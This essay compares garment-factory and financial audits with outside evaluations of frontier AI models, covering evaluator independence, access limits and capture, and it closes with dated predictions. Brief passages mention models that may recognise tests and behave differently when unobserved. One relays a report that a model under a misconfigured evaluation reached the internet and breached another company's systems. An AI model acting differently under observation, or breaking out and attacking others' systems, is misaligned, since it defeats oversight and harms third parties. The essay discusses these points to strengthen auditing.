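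Barring a factory also achieved less than before. Under the original system, brands had to drop both the barred factory and every other factory with the same owner. The Accord gave up this rule in return for a promise that the owners' associations would withdraw a barred factory's customs permit within four weeks. The associations took 13 months on average. They were never very likely to act quickly, because withdrawing a permit could put one of their own members out of business. Of the 57 factories barred by October 2024, at least 44 were still exporting more than 60 days later, and 13 of these were shipping to brands that had signed the Accord.

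The three groups that wrote the memo are not neutral, since they are witnesses to the Accord and want the unions to get their votes back. But their case relies mostly on customs data and the RSC's own documents. They also say that the RSC's senior staff are competent and that the trouble comes from the board.

Boiler inspections were slow, but outside pressure helped speed them up. By December 2024, four years after taking on boiler safety, the RSC had completed inspections at only 265 of 1,476 factories. The next month, a boiler exploded at HDF Apparels, a factory the programme covered, and injured at least 30 people. The RSC had never reported inspecting that boiler. Before the explosion, unions and campaigners had persuaded the board to hire 27 more engineers. By December 2025, inspectors had examined boilers at 835 of 1,343 factories and found critical faults in 302 of them.

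Hatem, who sits on the RSC's board, says it recently decided that inspectors may not add new findings after three inspections. This would give owners some certainty about costs, but a factory can still block an exit after the third visit.

The programme also leaves many workers out. Between 800 and 1,000 factories belong to neither of the main owners' associations, and neither the Accord, the Alliance nor the government's own scheme inspected them. Bossavie and colleagues cite an estimate that 54% of Bangladesh's garment factories in 2015 were unregistered subcontractors, where conditions are generally worse. The inspections cover safety, not wages or harassment, although the Accord announced that its complaints system would accept other problems from November 2025.

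More brands than ever have signed the International Accord, the successor to the Bangladesh Accord. In September 2026, its 300 signatories bought from more than 2,000 factories with 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan. The Pakistani agreement took effect again in January and will renew automatically until the end of 2029, according to the International Accord's *Brands and Trade Unions Extend Pakistan Accord for Continued Worker Safety Improvements* (2026). The Bangladeshi agreement expires on December 31, 2026. In April, brands and unions were preparing to negotiate an extension, and hundreds of factories had still not finished their repairs, according to the International Accord's *13 Years after Rana Plaza* (2026).

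### Naming factories in Cambodia

The Accord introduced publication, deadlines and the threat of lost orders at the same time, so its results can't show what any one of them achieved. Cambodia offers a better test of publication. A programme there publicly named factories that broke the rules, then stopped naming them but kept inspecting, and years later started naming them again.

In 1999, the United States agreed to let in more Cambodian clothing if labour standards improved, and the ILO set up Better Factories Cambodia to monitor them, according to Better Work, the international programme that grew out of the project. The project began in 2001, and the government required every exporting factory to take part. Monitors arrive unannounced in teams of at least two and check several hundred points, and the same team rarely returns to a factory. Until November 2006, the programme published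 a factory's name and violations after its second visit.

Ang, Brown and colleagues studied 1,154 of these inspections in *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance*. While the programme was naming factories, average compliance rose from 82.5% at the first visit to 84.8% at the second. After it stopped, the figures were 88.3% and 88.4%. Factories whose main buyer cared about its reputation kept improving, but more slowly. At the others, compliance fell but stayed above its starting level.

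Part of the slowdown may have occurred because factories in the later period started from a higher level and had less left to fix. Publicity also ended for all of them at the same time, so there was no comparison group that still faced it. The results do suggest that factories don't undo their improvements as soon as people stop looking. Once managers have reorganised the payroll or bought machine guards, going back may save them little.

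Manufacturers fought the return of public naming. Their association "clearly stated their opposition to transparency", the programme's chief technical adviser told The Phnom Penh Post. In March 2014, the programme still began publishing each factory's results on 21 critical issues, such as whether emergency doors were unlocked, and naming the 10 least compliant factories every three months, according to Human Rights Watch.

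*Lights On* (Robertson, 2019) found that the share of factories complying with the 21 critical issues then rose from 30% to 46%. But listing the worst factories did not seem to improve them. Many of them were struggling generally, and those that dealt with international buyers improved much more than the rest. A factory has little to lose by being on the list if its customers don't read it.

Publication may explain only part of the improvement, because the programme had also made the 21 issues its priority and its monitors may have pushed harder on them. Compliance on emergency exits and drills began to recover around the third quarter of 2013, before any names went online, although factories knew by then that publication was coming.

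Publishing audit results can also give factories more reason to stage compliance. In Human Rights Watch's *Better Factories Cambodia*, a worker says that in 2014 managers at his factory learned about two hours ahead that monitors were coming, and told everyone not to look at the visitors or speak to them. With that much notice, managers could also unlock an emergency door before the monitors arrived.

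The Cambodian studies come close to isolating the effect of publishing inspection results, because compulsory inspections continued throughout. They can't show that publication would work without those inspections, or without an important customer who cared about the results.

### Testing safety committees in Bangladesh

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment, *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau 2024). Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, worked with the Alliance, not the Accord. The Alliance helped pay for the study but had no right to review or block it.

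After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh required every factory with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Owners resisted, the government took two years to publish the detailed rules, and few factories complied. In 2017 and 2018, Boudreau studied 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers and randomly assigned 41 of them to the Alliance's committee programme. The other 43 had to wait until the study ended.

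In the chosen factories, two workers and two managers from each committee received two days of training. Each committee then wrote a plan for doing what the law required, such as inspecting the factory for risks every quarter. For six months, the Alliance asked for proof of each step and checked it by phone and in person. A factory that repeatedly failed to send proof moved closer to suspension by all 29 brands in the Alliance. The threat was credible because the Alliance suspended 179 factories over its lifetime.

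After three or four months, the factories scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on compliance with the committee law and 0.16 higher on a separate safety index. These gains are small, enough to move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 59th for compliance and the 56th for safety. Boudreau found no sign that wages or jobs suffered, and any loss of productivity was probably no more than about 3%.

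At the 62 factories with usable records, the share of workers who went to the factory's clinic fell by 15–16%. But the official injury registers showed slightly more injuries, mainly minor ones, most likely because stronger committees encouraged people to report them. Someone who looked only at the registers would have concluded that the committees made factories more dangerous.

At the last visit, about ten months after the start, the factories were still following the committee law better. They were also ahead on safety, but the difference was no longer large enough to rule out chance. Well-managed factories had gained the most. Badly managed ones had not improved, and their workers were less satisfied with their jobs than before, perhaps because the managers ran the committees badly too.

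Boudreau isolates the effect of enforcing the committee law on factories that already had a committee, at least on paper. The factories chosen for enforcement and the comparison factories all sold to Alliance brands and had the usual building inspections, so these can't explain the difference between the groups. But the chosen factories got training, close supervision and the threat of suspension together, so the study can't show whether the committees would have done anything without the supervision and the threat. Nobody died at any of the 84 factories during the experiment, so the study also can't show whether committees prevent the fires and collapses that led to the law.

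### The same features in AI

None of these studies tests the effect of preventing plants from choosing their auditors, which mattered a lot in Gujarat. The closest evidence is the RSC's record since factory owners joined its board, which fits the Gujarat result but has no comparison group.

The table sets the Accord's main features against the arrangements for AI as they stood in early December 2026.

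| Feature | Under the Accord | In AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding contract | Unions could take a brand to arbitration | Partial | Evaluators have agreements with companies about access, but the companies' commitments under the White House accord are voluntary |
| Auditor not chosen by the audited | A committee without factory owners hired the chief inspector | Absent | OpenAI and Anthropic picked their own evaluators, and the White House accord lets each company hire its auditor |
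| Publication by default | The inspector published every report within weeks | Partial | Evaluators publish their findings, but companies can have confidential evidence removed, and Transluce can't publish results on OpenAI's internal models |
| Paid repairs | Brands promised to make repairs affordable, though factories mostly paid | Present | An AI company controls its own budget and release dates, although a delay may let a rival get ahead |
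| Protected complaints | Workers could go to the inspector in confidence | Partial | Staff can talk to embedded evaluators, but OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers left colleagues unsure what they may share |
| Sanctions | Brands had to leave a factory that refused repairs | Partial | Governments can sometimes step in, but the Belfer Center found binding action after only one of 211 adverse findings |

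## How far factory audits can predict AI audits

Comparing AI evaluations with the Accord, or with the audits at Rana Plaza, is useful only if AI audits are likely to fail for the same reasons as factory audits. That argument has three premises:

1. Factory audits failed because of how brands and factories organised them, and not only because of poverty, weak governments or thin profit margins.
2. AI companies organise their audits in the same way, in the respects that mattered.
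3. Nothing special to AI cancels the effect.

If each of the three premises has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the whole argument has about a 51% chance of being right (0.8³). If the argument is wrong, AI audits could still fail, but factory audits would be a poor guide to how they would fail.

### What the disasters can't show

Auditors or inspectors had visited Tazreen, Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza before people died there. This sounds like strong evidence that audits don't work. But if brands audit nearly every factory they buy from, most disasters will happen in audited factories even if audits help a good deal. Suppose brands audit 90% of factories:

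| What an audit does to the risk of disaster | Share of disasters that happen in audited factories | Chance that three disasters all happen in audited factories |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 73% |
| Halves it | 82% | 55% |
| Cuts it by 80% | 64% | 27% |

Three disasters in audited factories are weak evidence that audits do nothing, because they are only about 1.3 times as likely if audits do nothing as if audits halve the risk. Even that ratio overstates the evidence, since campaigners and journalists wrote about these cases partly because auditors had been there. Hardly anyone studies the audited factories that stayed safe. If an auditor persuaded a manager to unlock a staircase, and everyone got out of a small fire the next year, probably nobody outside the factory heard about it.

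A disaster can still show how a particular audit failed. The fire at Ali Enterprises is enough to show that the factory should not have had a safety certificate. But to find out how often audits fail, and why, researchers have to compare factories that differ only in how they are audited.

### What the experiments add

In the Gujarat experiment, both groups of plants were in the same two regions and under the same regulator, so poverty and weak government can't explain why false passes fell by about 80% in only one group.

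Poverty may still make the problem worse, since a plant that can't afford to fix its violations has more reason to want a false pass. But the temptation exists in rich places too. Auditors in New York said employers had paid for audits of their hiring software and then declined to post them.

The way audits are organised explains why auditors passed bad factories, but it explains less about why those factories stayed bad after the audit. Honest audits in Gujarat reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act, and enforcing the safety committee law in Bangladesh did not improve badly managed factories.

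### Clients still pay financial auditors

American companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, so financial auditing is a hard case for the view that payment by the client ruins an audit. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. At listed companies, a board committee independent of management now hires the auditor, who may not sell most kinds of consulting to the same client. Investors can sometimes sue over a careless audit. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work. The board must inspect firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and other firms at least every three years, and it must publish the results.

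Investors seem to trust a company's accounts more once its auditor comes under public inspection. They reacted more strongly to the company's earnings news after inspections began. Inspections began at different times for different companies, so a general change in the stock market is an unlikely explanation.

PCAOB inspections still find many bad audits. The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. At the Big Four accounting firms, this share rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, 2025). In 2025 it was 8% at the Big Four, but 33% and 34% at the next two firms (Flook, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, 2026). For audits of brokerage firms,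 for which the PCAOB doesn't yet have a permanent inspection programme, the share was 66% (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

These percentages probably make auditing look worse than it is, because inspectors choose many of the audits for being risky. The PCAOB (2026) found such faults in three of the 64 Deloitte audits it reviewed, and it warns that a fault doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. The percentages also don't show how much the 2002 reforms improved audits, because nobody measured the same thing before the reforms.

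Improvement can also reverse. Across many countries, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022, then rose to 35% in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026). The six largest international networks did all of these audits, so the rise can't be due to inexperienced small firms.

The drop to 8% at the Big Four may be partly due to softer inspection. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), an article on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, calculates that the earlier trend would have led to 14% or 17%. The PCAOB had explained the previous year's smaller improvement in a press release and a staff study, but it said little about this one. The article suggests that inspectors may be under pressure to overlook faults at the largest firms.

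That is a suspicion, but the PCAOB has become weaker. It survived an attempt to abolish it, and then had its budget cut by 9% and its staff by about 5%, according to Canadian Accountant. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the chair left in July, and five under her acting successor.

So an audit the client pays for can still be worth having if someone else controls the hiring, checks the work and can punish the auditor. The reforms came as a package, like those in Gujarat, so nobody can say which part helped most. Financial auditors also have detailed accounting rules and can trace a payment to a bank statement, whereas AI evaluators have nothing as firm to check a company's claims against.

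### Are AI evaluations organised in the same way?

On most of the features that seem to matter in financial auditing, AI evaluations are closer to factory audits:

| | Factory social audit | Audit of an American listed company | AI evaluation, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The brand or factory | A board committee independent of management | Usually the AI company |
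| Who pays | The brand or factory | The company | Often donors, sometimes the company |
| Whether the law requires it | Rarely | Yes | Mostly not |
| Who rechecks the work | Almost nobody | The PCAOB | Nobody routinely |
| Who can sue over a careless audit | Hardly anyone in practice | Investors, in some cases | Courts have yet to decide |

AI companies also have a large say in what an audit covers. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators usually get non-public information under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. According to Constantin, OpenAI published four areas it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work.

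The company can also influence whom an embedded evaluator meets. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, NPR reports. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read the staff's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Still, an engineer could not tell the assessors something awkward without the company's knowledge.

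Factory audits are least useful for predicting how money will affect AI audits. Underpaid auditors in Gujarat made up readings, but METR is well funded, takes no fees and publishes under its own name, so it has little reason to invent a result. If AI evaluators fail as factory auditors did, the signs are more likely to be a narrow assignment, cautious wording and evidence that readers can't see. Commercial firms that depend on fees could still end up inventing results.

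### What makes a model easier to audit

A factory auditor can interview a few dozen workers, but an evaluator can copy a model and test it thousands of times. If 20 randomly chosen workers all honestly report no abuse, the auditor can be 95% confident that abuse affects fewer than about 14% of the workforce. After 3,000 independent tests without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the model fails less than about 0.1% of the time.

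That is an advantage, but it has two limits. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a model that carries out ten million tasks a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the model recognises all 3,000 as tests, running more of them won't show how it behaves in real use.

Records of ordinary use avoid that problem and also let evaluators check past behavior. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, evaluators can search the previous months' records for earlier attempts, whereas factory auditors can't go back and check whether the exits were locked last spring. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen.

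There are also few frontier AI companies. A public inspector could put 20 people in each of the six that signed the White House accord. At $500,000 a person, that would cost $60 million a year, about a fifth of the $306 million that the PCAOB collects from companies and brokers. But a small field also gives each company more power over its evaluators. An AI evaluator that loses access to one of the six loses a sixth of its field, whereas the auditing firm that Short and colleagues studied had inspected thousands of factories, so losing one would have mattered little.

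Governments already do some of the testing without relying on fees. By May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to its parent agency, NIST. Developers often gave the center versions with weaker safeguards or none. But companies could leave their agreements with the center at any time, according to The Next Web. In August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House planned to show its rules for vetting models only to selected companies. Without the rules, the public can't tell what a model had to do to pass.

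### What makes it harder

Evaluators have no agreed way to measure many of the hazards that worry them most. A factory auditor who finds a locked exit knows it should be open, but an evaluator who sees a model behave well in a thousand tests may not know whether it would behave well with more power. The PCAOB can call an audit deficient because accountants broadly agree on what a sufficient one looks like, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to develop that standard while inspecting.

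AI audit results also go out of date sooner than factory audit results. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, whereas a factory staircase found to be wide enough in June will still be so in November. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and by mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, so some of its findings may concern models that customers have stopped using by the time Apollo publishes them. Findings about OpenAI's training methods and monitoring should last longer.

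Few people can audit AI models, and the companies building the models want to hire the same people. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand.

Embedding also makes evaluators more likely to befriend the staff. Factory auditors leave after a few days, yet teams recorded fewer violations when a member had been to the factory before. An embedded evaluator may share an office with the staff for months. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise their friends.

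An AI test can also cause harm directly, unlike a check of a factory's fire exits. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, relays a report that the testing firm Irregular misconfigured a cybersecurity evaluation of Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1, and that the model got onto the internet and breached another company's systems. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to control how outsiders test their models, but they can also use it as an excuse to avoid scrutiny.

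An AI company can't drop itself the way a clothing brand can drop a dangerous factory, but outsiders could supply some of the missing pressure. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy and to insist that the companies selling them have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. They also want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude such risks from their policies. A government department or an insurer could then drop a company after a bad audit report. This pressure would do little about a model that the company uses only internally.

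AI may endanger everyone, which affects the politics of auditing more than its accuracy. Shoppers in Europe were not at risk from unsafe factories in Dhaka, so they could forget about the danger. Voters who think AI endangers them personally have a stronger reason to demand proper inspection. But they are scattered and lack inside knowledge, and nobody represents them as the unions represented garment workers in the Accord.

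The advantages help evaluators find failures they can describe and count. They do much less to limit the company's control over which evaluators it lets in, what it shows them and what they may publish. The effect seen in factories may therefore be weaker in AI audits for some hazards, but it probably doesn't disappear.

### Access first or rules first?

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to build closer relationships with the assessors and help establish good practice. This is a reasonable argument for starting with voluntary access, because a law written in 2024 might have required tests of the final checkpoint and missed internal use. Voluntary access has also produced results that embarrassed the company that granted it. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about its early warning threshold, although no law required Anthropic to give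 METR access. The terms of access can improve too. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with a more complete assessment and broader access in early 2027.

Critics worry that weak audits will make stronger rules seem unnecessary. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. All three groups became less keen on strict environmental rules, but only when told that nearly all the companies in an industry had joined a fairly modest voluntary programme. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* also supports this concern, with a theoretical model in which letting companies regulate themselves saves administrative costs but causes delay.

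Clothing brands had been auditing factories for about 20 years before the Rana Plaza collapse pushed them to sign the Accord. Nobody knows whether governments would have acted sooner without the audits. AI companies have a mixed record on voluntary promises. When their public conduct was scored against the commitments they made to the White House in 2023, the top six companies scored at least 60%. On protecting their models from theft, though, the average across all the companies was 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

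So far, voluntary access hasn't stopped legislators from acting. In California, the sponsors of SB 813 and AB 1405 announced in June that they were amending the bills to work together (MLex, *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems*, 2026). Both became law in September. In Congress, a weak federal law that replaces stronger state ones is a greater risk than no law at all. WLF (2026), a legal foundation's blog, calls the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act the latest attempt to override state AI laws.

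The critics have the better evidence about politics, though it comes from environmental policy. The White House accord covers enough of the American industry to nearly match the condition in the experiments. Supporters of early access are right that evaluators need practice before anyone can write detailed rules. But a legislature can decide who picks the evaluator, and whether a company may end the work after a bad finding, without knowing how to measure deception. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, written by a member of Fathom in the Washington Examiner, makes a similar case for legislating early. It accepts that the science is nowhere near what serious oversight needs but still backs a law on licensed verifiers.

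### Predictions

If the comparison with factories is sound, these predictions should mostly come true, provided that companies go on choosing their own evaluators:

| Prediction | Deadline | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce reports at least one refused request or removal at OpenAI that limited its conclusions | June 30, 2027 | Its report on the pilot describes none |
| Apollo leaves at least one of its four claims about OpenAI undecided because of limits on access or publication | September 30, 2027 | Its reports give a supported answer on all four |
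| No outside evaluator at OpenAI can both read internal staff messages and talk to any employee without telling the company | December 31, 2027 | An evaluator confirms that it can do both |
| At most one of the six companies in the White House accord has an auditor that publicly reports a serious breach | December 31, 2027 | Auditors at two or more of them do |
| No federal law in force makes a frontier company accept an evaluator it didn't choose | December 31, 2027 | Such a law takes effect |
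| Companies respond publicly to less than a third of the significant adverse findings published in 2027 | June 30, 2028 | A count by the Belfer Center's method reaches a third |
| Evaluators chosen by the company usually report fewer serious problems than government testers who examine the same model for the same hazard | December 31, 2028 | In ten or more such pairs, they report at least as many in half or more |

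If Transluce or Apollo publishes nothing by the deadline, the prediction for that organization remains unresolved. Transluce has already agreed not to publish results on internal models, so that restriction doesn't count as a removal.

Some of these predictions are stronger tests than others. Congress is slow to pass most laws, so the absence of one would be weak evidence that voluntary audits had caused the delay. Auditors under the accord might report no serious breaches because the companies had behaved well. The prediction about staff access is a stronger test, because people who expect voluntary access to deepen should expect that prediction to be wrong.

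The comparison with government testers comes closest to what researchers did in Gujarat, where a second team measured the same smoke. It is also the hardest to carry out. Government testers would have to publish enough of their results for outsiders to match them with the evaluators' reports, and they would need access that the company couldn't withdraw after a bad finding. Without that access, both sets of testers would depend on the company's goodwill, and their agreement would prove little.
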